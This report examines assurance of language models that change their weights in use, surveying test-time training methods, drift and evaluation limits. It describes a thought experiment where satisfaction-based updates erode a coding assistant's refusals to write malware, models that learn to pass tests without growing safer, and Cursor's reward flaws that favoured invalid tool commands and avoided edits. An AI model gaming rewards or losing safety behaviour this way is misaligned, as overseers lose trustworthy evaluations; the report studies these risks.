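# Assuring language models that change their weights in use, in healthcare, finance and logistics

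## What it means for a model to change after deployment

A large language model takes in text and produces text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of stored numbers, called its weights. In nearly every product now on sale, the weights change only when a new version of the model is released. Some newer systems, most of them still in research, change part of their weights during use, based on the inputs people give them. Such systems would clearly be useful to hospitals, banks and freight companies, because treatments, frauds and shipping routes change between software releases. But these sectors also rely on validation, approval and audit, and those practices mostly depend on the model in use being the one that was tested. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system does what it should and continues to do so, which is much harder when its weights change in use.

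### Weights, training and the frozen model

Today's language models are neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them. The training software feeds a language model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

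A language model's knowledge, manners and refusals are all stored in the same weights, so training it on something new can damage what it could do before. Researchers first saw the severe form, called catastrophic forgetting, in toy networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that it persists in modern language models, with some evidence that it is worse in larger ones. Safety behaviour is just as exposed as knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that nothing separates the weights that produce a model's refusals from those that produce its abilities.

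That is one reason why developers fix the weights before release. Another is that if a chatbot's weights changed with every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily train it to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training if they sent enough messages. There is also a commercial reason, since customers expect what worked yesterday to work today. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in an interview that IBM published: "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust."

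A frozen model is a model whose weights do not change between one release and the next. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. They may be training a successor in the meantime, and outsiders often have little idea how frequently a provider replaces one version with another. A frozen model can still give different answers to the same question, because most products generate words partly at random and the text surrounding the question varies from one use to the next.

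Training all the weights of a large model is expensive, so people who want to customise one often leave the released weights (the base weights) unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that works alongside them. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). According to Transformer, a LoRA adapter takes up about as much memory as one short phone video. Google already lets business customers adjust its Gemini models this way. LoRA is better suited to modest changes than to teaching a model wholly new skills. A model with an adapter is still frozen if the developer trains the adapter before release and then leaves it unchanged, but not if the adapter keeps changing during use, even though the base weights stay the same.

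### Four changes that look alike from outside

Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends one dose on Monday and a different one on Thursday. The change could have four different causes, and an auditor needs to know which one produced it.

A model's answer may change because someone has altered the prompt, which can include standing instructions from the hospital and documents that the software looks up. Looking up documents this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the pharmacy replaced its dosing sheet on Wednesday, the model would give a new answer on Thursday with the same weights.

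Many assistants also store details from past conversations in a separate database and paste the relevant ones into later prompts. This can make an assistant seem to have learned something when its weights have not changed. Such memory features are spreading. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, from October 2026, describes an "active memory" in Meta's newest models that carries details across conversations, though nothing in Meta's description implies that the weights change.

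A third possibility is that the vendor installed a new version on Wednesday night, in which case the weights do differ. If the vendor trained the new version on data from use but released it only after it passed a set of tests, the change is a gated update, and each version is a frozen model.

Or the weights may have moved while the assistant was answering questions. This is test-time adaptation: changing some of a model's weights during use, from the inputs it receives. Research papers also call it test-time training or test-time learning, and they do not all draw its borders in the same place. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the general case as

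φ⁺ = Update(φ; D, F)

where φ is whatever part of the system the software can write to, D is the inputs that arrive during use, and F is any feedback from users, tools or surroundings, which may be empty. The system then uses the new state φ⁺ to answer. They leave out the temporary values that a network computes while it produces an answer, and they also leave out data that a developer saves for a separate training run later. But their φ can be an external memory as well as weights, so a product that only keeps notes would qualify. For assurance the narrower meaning is the useful one, because an auditor can read a note and cannot read a weight.

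Retrieval and weight updates differ most clearly in how an operator can fix a problem. If retrieval brings in a harmful document, the operator can delete it. If an update has introduced something harmful into the weights, the operator can restore an earlier copy and lose everything the model has learned since, or try to remove only the harmful change, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

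### How long a change lasts

Systems that adapt during use differ most in when, if ever, they return to the released weights. One hypothetical query can illustrate them all. A clerk at a freight company pastes in a booking form and asks which documents a shipment of lithium batteries needs. In what follows, W₀ is the released weights, x₁ is the clerk's input, and U is the update rule, meaning the whole procedure that turns an input into a weight change.

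Under *per-query adaptation*, the system computes W₁ = U(W₀, x₁), answers the clerk with W₁, and then restores W₀, so it answers the next person's question, x₂, with U(W₀, x₂). If the procedure involves no randomness, anyone who submits the same form next week will get an answer from the same weights, whatever other people have asked in the meantime.

*Session adaptation* keeps the changed weights until the conversation or task ends. When the clerk then asks what happens if the batteries travel by air, the system moves from W₁ to W₂ = U(W₁, x₂), so the second answer depends on both inputs and their order. When the conversation closes, the system returns to W₀. A colleague's conversation has its own changed weights, so the company may have as many models in service as it has open conversations. This is practical mainly because copying a small adapter takes few computing resources.

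In *continual adaptation*, the system updates its weights after each input or batch of inputs, Wₜ = U(Wₜ₋₁, xₜ), and never resets them. When another clerk asks about a container of frozen fish that evening, the battery form and the day's other queries have all helped shape the weights that produce her answer. If the form contained a mistake, those weights may carry some trace of it.

### Drift, and the appeal of adapting to it

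The case for letting a deployed model change its weights rests largely on drift, a change over time in the inputs that a model receives or in the relation between those inputs and the right answers. Either can change without the other. When a medical society publishes a new treatment guideline, the patients are the same as last month, but the right recommendation for some of them is different. When criminals invent a new kind of payment fraud, a bank's model starts to receive transactions unlike anything in its training data. If a port closes overnight, the best route for a container becomes impossible, but a frozen model with no fresh information will keep recommending it as fluently as before.

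Niu and colleagues claim that a model frozen at training time inevitably degrades. That seems too strong for a task that hardly changes, but few tasks in these three sectors are so stable. A frozen model will also repeat a mistake however often a user corrects it, unless somebody changes its instructions or documents. Changing the model may also save money. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an overview from a technology newsletter, describes start-ups that want to compress frequently used information into a system instead of paying for the model to process the same documents at the start of every session. They expect a small model adjusted this way to beat a much larger general one on the narrow task it has seen before.

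New inputs can reveal drift, however, without supplying the correct answers. A week of doctors' questions may show that doctors are asking about a new drug, but not what the new guideline recommends, unless somebody quotes the guideline or corrects the model. Without such a correction, the system has to train on a substitute, such as a pseudo-label, which is an answer that the model itself produced and that the update rule treats as correct. Niu and colleagues warn that training on a model's own predictions can reinforce its errors. Adaptation may therefore help most where the form of the inputs has changed, and least where the correct answer has changed and nothing in the inputs reveals it. A closed port is an example of the second case, and an up-to-date list of ports in the prompt may handle it better than a change to the weights.

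### What a test result describes

Before a model is released, an evaluator tests it and reports the results. The report is useful to users because the developer then releases the model with the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant to show what happens when the weights change after release. In testing, the assistant refuses to write malicious software. After release, its weights are updated according to user satisfaction. Some users object to refusals and explain, often truthfully, that they are security professionals, and they are happier when the assistant complies. Over thousands of such exchanges, the updates make the assistant less likely to refuse, even though nobody has attacked the system. The refusal rate in the test report was measured on weights that are no longer in use.

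This is a thought experiment and gives no measured rate of decay. Many updates may be too small to alter any answer that matters, but the original test cannot show which ones, because it covered only W₀. A hospital or bank wants to know about every set of weights that the update rule might produce from W₀ as it processes inputs nobody has seen yet.

Restoring the base weights W₀ after each query keeps errors from accumulating, but it does not remove the problem. Under per-query adaptation, W₀ is stored and fully tested, but the system adapts before it answers. Almost every answer therefore comes from weights that existed for a few seconds and that no evaluator examined.

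Testing more often is the natural response, but the tests can themselves change the model. If a model adapts to whatever it receives, it also learns from the test questions, and it may get better at passing tests without getting any safer. An evaluator can avoid this by testing a copy with the updates switched off, but the result describes only the model as it was when copied. Continual updates also make responsibility harder to assign. After a harmful answer, investigators have to work out whether the original training, the later updates or both produced it, and a continually adapting model has no natural version numbers to help them.

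### How far this has reached real products

At the start of 2026, the large general models did not yet change their weights in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning without losing what it already knows, had not arrived at scale for frontier models. In February Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told a summit in India that today's models are largely "frozen" after training and cannot learn continuously from experience (Gaurav, 2026). Gradient Flow counts more than 20 start-ups whose business depends on some form of continual learning, but its definition includes memories and revised instructions, which it finds are arriving first. It considers routine weight updates harder and calls them a trust problem.

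The strongest example of a model whose weights closely follow its use is Composer, the coding model of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes how Cursor retrains it. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs its test suites on the result, and deploys the new version if no significant regression appears. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's own figures from a comparison on live users show fairly small improvements, with Composer's edits staying in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%.

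Although this update is fast, it is gated, so no user receives an answer from weights that have not been tested. The training signal still produced unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool command. Because these commands carried no penalty, training favoured them on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Another flaw in the reward made it safer for the model to ask a clarifying question than to attempt a risky edit, and the rate of editing fell until the company noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. A system that updates without testing has less protection against such failures than Cursor, which tests each of its five-hourly releases.

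Cursor runs a similar loop for Tab, its feature that suggests a programmer's next action. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather data for the next step. Other firms now sell tools for running such loops. Datawizz (2026) announced a product in January that turns customers' production data into training material and checks each update against real traffic before release. The announcement uses customer support as its example.

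Language models that change their weights without a release step are still mostly confined to research. Google's Titans design runs a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights when the input differs from what it predicted. Google followed it with Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network change at different speeds. Goodhart said in the IBM interview that the published results do not solve the problem of forgetting. In June, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposed continual learning as a service for language-model agents, but it still presented adapting from accumulated experience while retaining earlier capabilities as an open research problem.

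Developers differ over how soon this will change. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a little more cautious on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but thought most of the economic value could come without one, since a model can already take in days' worth of human reading in a single prompt. One route to continual learning he mentioned was to make prompts longer. That would leave the weights frozen, so a company could announce that it has "solved" continual learning even if its model does not change in use. The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, however, argues that learning in the weights themselves may be closer than most people assume.

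Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will first take hold in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback. Coding fits that description well. Jackson and colleagues note that Composer gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. In logistics, the effects of a closed port also show up quickly. But a bank may wait months to find out whether a borrower will repay, and a hospital may wait even longer to learn whether a treatment was right. In that time, a continually adapting model could have changed its weights many times.

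## How the weights are updated during use

Almost all update rules rest on gradient descent, the same series of small corrections by which developers train a model in the first place. The system sets the model an exercise, computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does, and adjusts the weights:

W′ = W − η∇L(W)

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

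The hard part of designing an update rule is choosing the training task. When a clerk asks which documents a shipment needs, the system has no correct answer to train on, so designers must choose a task that the system can score by itself and hope that getting better at it will also improve the model's answers. They have tried using the solved examples in a prompt, the wording of the question, the model's own most common answer, and the next word of a long document.

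### Training on the examples in the prompt

Some prompts do contain right answers. A user who wants invoices coded in a company's own way may paste in five coded invoices, followed by a sixth for the model to code. A frozen model can often pick up the pattern from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to train the model on the examples as well.

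Their method would turn the five invoices into five practice problems. Each problem hides the code of one invoice and shows the other four in full:

d_j = ({(x_k, y_k)}_{k≠j}, x_j, y_j)

Here x is an input, y is its answer, and j marks the example the model has to answer. Shuffling the other examples gives more problems. The team's main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles that each show two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The team also rotated, flipped and recoloured the grids, since the changed puzzles still follow a consistent rule. This gave up to 250 practice problems per puzzle.

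The loss covers the hidden answer and also the answers of the examples that come before it:

L = −log p(y_test | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x_test) − Σ_k log p(y_k | x₁, y₁, …, x_k)

Each term is large when the model assigns a low probability to a correct answer. The updates change only a LoRA adapter, and each puzzle gets a new one, so this is per-query adaptation.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the team had first trained on artificial puzzles, solved 18.3% of ARC's public validation set without test-time training and 47.1% with it. A model from another project, BARC, scored 53.0% with test-time training. Adding program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that reproduces the examples and then runs it on the test grid, raised the score to 61.9%, though a table in the paper lists 62.8%. The average human score is 60.2%.

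The 47.1% score did not come from the weight changes alone, because the system also answered several rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle and took a vote among its answers. On puzzles that ARC's organisers keep hidden, the combined system scored 47.5%. Frozen models have overtaken it, with OpenAI's o3 listed at 82.8% in the same table.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because both versions of the model had the same ten examples and neither used voting. Training on the examples raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Nine tasks gained at least five percentage points, but accuracy on evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the method suits tasks with a regular pattern better than tasks that need step-by-step calculation, though they call the reason an open question.

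They also tried sharing one adapter between tasks. On ARC, a small model solved 29 puzzles with separate adapters and 7 fewer with a shared one. On BIG-Bench Hard, sharing helped. They explain that ARC puzzles all look similar as input, so training on one can interfere with another, whereas BIG-Bench tasks have different written instructions and some teach related skills. A company deciding whether to reset the weights between queries would therefore have to test both options on its own mix of work.

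### Lowering the model's surprise at its input

Most prompts contain no solved examples. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, propose a method called TLM that trains on the question alone, by making its wording less surprising to the model. They measure surprise by perplexity:

P(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

T is the number of tokens in the input, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A note full of unfamiliar abbreviations has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

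It is not obvious that a model which predicts questions better will also answer them better. Hu and colleagues argue that one small training step on a question x changes the log-probability of its right answer y by roughly

η⟨g_x, g_y⟩

where g_x is the gradient of the question's log-probability and g_y is the gradient of the answer's. The product is positive when both gradients pull the weights in broadly the same direction. They checked 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, and the product was not negative in 98.75% of the batches. This is good evidence that the step helps on average. It is weaker evidence about any single question, because a batch of 50 can come out positive when several of its members do not.

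TLM skips inputs that the model already finds easy. It minimises S(x)·P(x), where the weight S(x) is

S(x) = λ·P(x)/P₀ if P(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise

Hu and colleagues set P₀ to e³, about 20, and λ to 0.1. An input with a perplexity of 15 has no effect on the model, one with a perplexity of 40 gets a weight of about 0.2, and one with a perplexity of 200 gets a weight of about 1. The most unusual inputs therefore have the most influence, and in a working service these would include garbled scans as well as new terminology.

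TLM updates only a LoRA adapter, which in the TLM tests preserved the model's ability at school mathematics better than updating all the weights did. The adapter carries over from one batch to the next until the test set ends, so the model adapts continually within a benchmark.

Hu and colleagues report their main results for an offline setting, in which the model trains on the collected questions, without their answers, before answering them. They score answers to specialist questions by ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Offline training raised Llama 3 8B's score on geography from 0.245 to 0.321. An online version, which answers questions as they arrive and updates the adapter once every 100 questions, scored 0.279. On agriculture the model scored higher online than offline, but on medicine and finance it lost most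 of the gain. The online results are the better guide to a live service, because a live service cannot train on questions it has not yet received.

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% on specialist subjects. In their offline results, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject improved by at least that much, and the other two improved by about 16%. The selection rule contributes little to this, raising Llama 3 8B's scores by 0.6% to 5.1% compared with training on every question. It is more useful for saving computation. In the online test it cut training steps from 5,000 to 1,514, because the model assigned a low probability to fewer questions as it adapted.

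An older method, TENT, from 2021, minimises the entropy of the model's output instead:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to each possible output. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability sits on one option, so TENT makes a model more confident in whatever it already favours. For an image classifier that picks one label from a fixed list, this can be helpful. But a language model makes a long series of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it, and misplaced confidence in one token affects everything that follows. Entropy also takes no account of whether the text makes sense. A model that repeated a single word for ever with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero.

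In Hu and colleagues' comparison, TENT reduced Llama 3 8B's geography score from 0.245 to 0.078, and its score on Dolly, a set of general instructions, from 0.367 to 0.004. It did much less harm on tasks with short, exact answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model fell from 76.1% to 75.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better with TENT than with TLM. The evidence against minimising entropy therefore applies mainly to free text.

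### Step sizes that differ between layers

TLM keeps its adapter from one question to the next. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, also train on the wording of the prompt, but they take at most five steps, generate the answer and discard the adapter. With so few steps, each one has to be large, which turns out to be dangerous.

With a fixed learning rate, the first update step slightly improved Llama 3.3 70B's predictions of the reference answers, but the second made them much worse. The losses that Xu and colleagues report correspond to a perplexity of about 9 before adaptation, 350 after two steps and 98,000 after five. Qwen3 32B hardly changed with the same updates. An update rule that is harmless with one model can therefore severely damage another, so a company that changes its base model cannot rely on earlier tests of the rule.

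Xu and colleagues' remedy is ScaleNet, a small second neural network that reads a summary of the prompt and sets the size of each step separately for each layer of the main model:

φ_ℓ ← φ_ℓ − η·s_ℓ·∇L

φ_ℓ stands for the adapter weights in layer ℓ, and s_ℓ is the multiplier that ScaleNet chooses for that layer at that step. With ScaleNet, one step brought the 70B model's perplexity down from about 9.1 to 5.3, and five steps did no serious damage. The comparison somewhat flatters ScaleNet, because the fixed learning rate was five times the base rate that ScaleNet adjusts.

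The effect on the model's written output was smaller. Five steps with ScaleNet raised the 70B model's ROUGE-Lsum score from 0.233 to 0.273. Xu and colleagues caution that this measure is very sensitive to style, which is also a reason to be careful with TLM's results. There, a 3-billion-parameter Llama improved from 0.708 to 0.735 when the prompt contained the passage with the answer, but fell from 0.277 to 0.251 when it contained only a question. Training on a prompt seems mainly to help a model use information already in the prompt.

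ScaleNet also has to be trained beforehand on about 30,000 labelled examples for each pairing of model and dataset, although the method needs no labels in use. An evaluator also has to examine this second trained network.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning lets a model try a task, scores each attempt and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring normally depends on knowing the right answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, replace the right answer with a vote. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer, y*, becomes the pseudo-label:

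R(ŷ_i) = 1 if ŷ_i = y*, and 0 otherwise

ŷ_i is the i-th answer and R is its reward. The update then changes the model's weights θ to raise the expected reward, θ ← θ + η∇E[R].

Suppose a clerk asks how many 20-kilogram cartons a pallet with a 1,150-kilogram limit can carry. The right answer is 57, since a 58th carton would bring the load to 1,160 kilograms. The model answers eight times, and the table shows one set of answers in which the majority is right and another in which it is wrong.

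| Answer | Times given, majority right | Reward for each | Times given, majority wrong | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (right) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 58 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the majority is right, every answer gets the reward an answer sheet would have given it, and the update makes 57 more likely. In the other case, the model tends to round 57.5 up, so the majority answer is 58. The update then makes 58 more likely and 57 less likely, and only the two answers of 50 get the correct reward. If the question comes up again, 58 will probably win the vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, with a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round.

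*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority can be wrong. The model may favour the right answer overall but give the wrong one more often in a small sample, or it may favour the wrong answer overall. If the model in the example gave only two answers, the right one, 57, with a probability of 60% and the wrong one, 58, with 40%, then 58 would win outright in about 17% of votes among eight answers, but only about 4% of votes among 64. If the probabilities were reversed, a larger vote would make the wrong result more likely. The paper concludes that the system generally cannot detect this second kind of error without outside information.

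Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and reported large gains in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, which varies more in difficulty. The MATH-500 score was close to what the same model achieved when they trained it on the real answers. The model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorised answers. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly from 29.1% to 27.7%.

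The method works on AIME even though the vote initially found the right answer to only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were nevertheless correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the winning answer and rightly earned nothing. The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because when the winning answer is wrong, every rewarded attempt is wrong too and any right attempt goes unrewarded. The rewards that are correctly withheld in these cases discourage many wrong answers but don't show the model which answer is right.

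Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to stop and state its answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, and it wrote more than 2,300 tokens for each easy problem. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easy problems, using about 620 tokens for each. On the hardest problems, where knowledge presumably matters more, its score rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

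The experiments also differ from live use. Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark as a block, for 10 rounds on MATH-500 and 80 on AIME, and carried the weights over from question to question. They leave continuous streams of questions to future work. Their results are therefore better evidence about what a company might gain from a gated update, trained on a month of unanswered questions, than about a model that changes between customers.

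Several variants from 2026 make the vote more cautious. *What If Consensus Lies?* proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and using unpopular answers as examples of what to avoid. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* criticises the vote for discarding everything except the winning answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular mistake. This improvement is available mainly where answers are easy to check. A calculator would settle the question about the pallet, but few tools could settle whether a doctor should change a patient's treatment.

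### Models that update as they read

All these methods add a training procedure to an ordinary language model. Other researchers build the updates into the model's design, as a form of memory for long texts. A standard language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each token separately and stores much of the model's general knowledge. The attention layer uses information from every earlier token, so it allows almost perfect recall, but the computation for each new token grows with the length of the text.

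Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit attention to the last 8,000 or so tokens and let the model store older material in its weights. Their model, TTT-E2E, reads about 1,000 tokens, checks how well it predicted each of them, takes one training step and reads on:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η·(1/b) Σ_t ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

b is the number of tokens in the batch, and ℓ_t is the loss on token t, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Only MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. A new text starts again from W₀.

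In a simplified version of the design, adding such updates to a model trained in the usual way was only slightly better than having no memory. Tandon and colleagues instead choose W₀ for how well the model performs while it is updating. During training, they run the updates on each text and adjust W₀ to lower the average loss along the way, (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(W_{t−1}). An evaluator who switched the updates off to get a stable test would therefore be testing a model its developers never meant anyone to run on long texts.

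With 3 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted the next token slightly better than a comparable model with full attention, and it kept that advantage as the texts grew longer. These results are averages over all tokens. Tandon and colleagues say the method compresses the text and loses many details, so the model may predict well on average and still forget a container number or dose. The model also trains on its own output after each full batch of tokens it writes, so its weights can change over the course of a long answer.

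TTT-E2E has to be trained for the purpose from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted a method that works with existing models. They let the last matrix of weights in an MLP, W_down, change after each chunk of text:

W_down ← W_down + η·V̂ᵀZ

Z holds the MLP's internal signals for the chunk, and V̂ is a target containing information about the tokens that come next. The model processes each chunk with the current weights before updating them. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

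In effect, the update stores associations between a token and what followed it. Feng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a token reappears, the update raises the score of the token that followed it the first time and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. This helps the model recall a document's contents, including any errors. They report better results for Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens. The model needed some further training first, so its released weights would differ from those earlier evaluators had tested.

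Google's Titans and Nested Learning, the approach behind its experimental Hope model, are related. According to Tandon and colleagues, both grew out of an exercise in which a layer learns to predict one internal representation of a token, its value, from another, its key:

ℓ = ‖g(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

g is the small network whose weights W change, and θ_K x and θ_V x are the key and the value of token x. Feng and colleagues object that this exercise teaches a layer to memorise the current token, which is not quite what a language model needs to do. In a small comparison by Tandon and colleagues, a model with attention to recent tokens only had a loss of 2.827. Adding an earlier key-and-value method brought it to 2.818, and TTT-E2E reached 2.805. They did not test Hope itself in that comparison, so it does not rank Google's design against theirs.

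Ordinary models can also train on a long document without being redesigned. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model picks out the passages that seem relevant to the question and then trains on them. The result depends heavily on which passages the model picks. If it misses an exception on page 90 of a contract, the update will not include that exception.

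### Cost and delay

Researchers report the extra computation inconsistently, and seldom in seconds per query. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), which introduced the term and studied image classifiers, reported that each prediction took 2 × batch size × number of steps times as long as an ordinary one. With the standard ten steps and a batch of 32, that would be 640 times. The paper suggested skipping the updates for the roughly 80% of inputs on which the classifier already did well, but had not tested this thoroughly.

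The clearest figure for language models comes from Akyürek and colleagues, who took about 12 hours to train on and answer 100 ARC puzzles using one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle. That delay might be acceptable for a customs classification that someone will review the next day, but not for a dispatcher with a driver on the phone. The average time per query falls if one adapter can serve many queries. On most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, an adapter trained on ten examples answered 240 questions.

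TTRL needs far more computation. Zuo and colleagues used eight A100s, and if each of their 80 rounds on AIME covered every question once, the model produced 5,120 answers per question. They do not report the resulting delay, and a delay per query would mean little because TTRL runs on a whole set of questions before answering any of them. TLM and ScaleNet should need much less computation, since TLM takes only one step per selected question and ScaleNet takes up to five steps per prompt, but neither Hu and colleagues (TLM) nor Xu and colleagues (ScaleNet) report times.

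Updating the weights can save time on long texts. TTT-E2E does the same amount of work for each token however long the text is, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster than full attention on an Nvidia H100. The self-guided method starts out slower than reading the whole document, but it needs less compute than comparable training methods as documents get longer.

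## Deciding whether the weights should change at all

If a company's model is becoming outdated, the company can update the documents the model looks up, put worked examples in the prompt, or train a new version and test it before release. All three are easier to assure than letting the model change its weights during use, so the company should first check whether one of them would be enough.

### How quickly frozen models go out of date

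Freezing a model carries its own risk, because drift can make the model perform worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI*, an article on using AI in hospital pathology, cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The article describes this decline as a risk rather than a certainty.

How fast a model declines matters more, and that varies widely. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows a fraud detector through four periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alerts that are correct with the share of frauds it catches, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher, but they declined as well. Models that predict deaths in intensive care seem to decline much more slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*,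 a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852 on patients from 2018. AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A model trained on 2017 patients scored 0.878, and one trained on 2013 patients scored slightly higher.

Better training before release can also slow the decline. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares clinical models on patient data from Duke. A model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5% of its performance in two years, while one trained to withstand drift lost 2.64%.

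Those are conventional prediction models, but language models' knowledge also goes out of date. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), models trained on text from one year predict text from nearby years best, and they do worse on later text than on earlier text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested eight major language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, and the models often gave the outdated answer. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models can tell if a citation is genuine. For four of the nine models, the share of real citations wrongly flagged rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on papers from 2024 and 2025.

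However, *Test of Time* (2025) found no such decline among eight frontier models over 26 months, using questions that a language model had written from research papers. Rewording the questions in another benchmark removed the decline it had shown. A company therefore can't infer much from a model's age alone and has to test the model on recent cases from its own work.

The stronger argument for freezing the weights is that it makes the model easier to audit, because earlier tests still apply to the weights in use. Freezing only partly ensures that the model's behaviour is known. The models in *HALLMARK* had the same weights for old and new citations, yet some made far more errors on the new ones. *Validation is not enough* makes a similar point about hospitals, where records and working practices keep changing after a model passes validation.

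It is also unclear how well adaptation would reverse the decline. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that the evidence for automated retraining in healthcare comes largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data, with little from live use.

### Six options, from easiest to hardest to assure

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of modifying a trained model by what changes, why, what data the change needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects, and what kind of model it is. How long a change lasts is the most useful dimension here, because it largely determines what evaluators have to test. The table orders the categories by how much of the system an evaluator can examine before the system answers anyone, though the taxonomy itself does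 not rank them.

| Option | How long the change lasts, in the taxonomy's terms | What it can fix | What it cannot fix | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and prompting | Version-persistent: until someone edits the documents or prompt | Missing or outdated facts | A skill the model lacks | Whether the system finds the right passages and uses them |
| Many examples in the prompt | Session-ephemeral, or version-persistent in a standing prompt | Unfamiliar categories and formats | Most weaknesses in hard reasoning | Results for the chosen examples in different orders |
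| Gated updates | Permanent, on a schedule or as needed | Recurring errors with known right answers | Changes that arrive between releases | A full test of every version |
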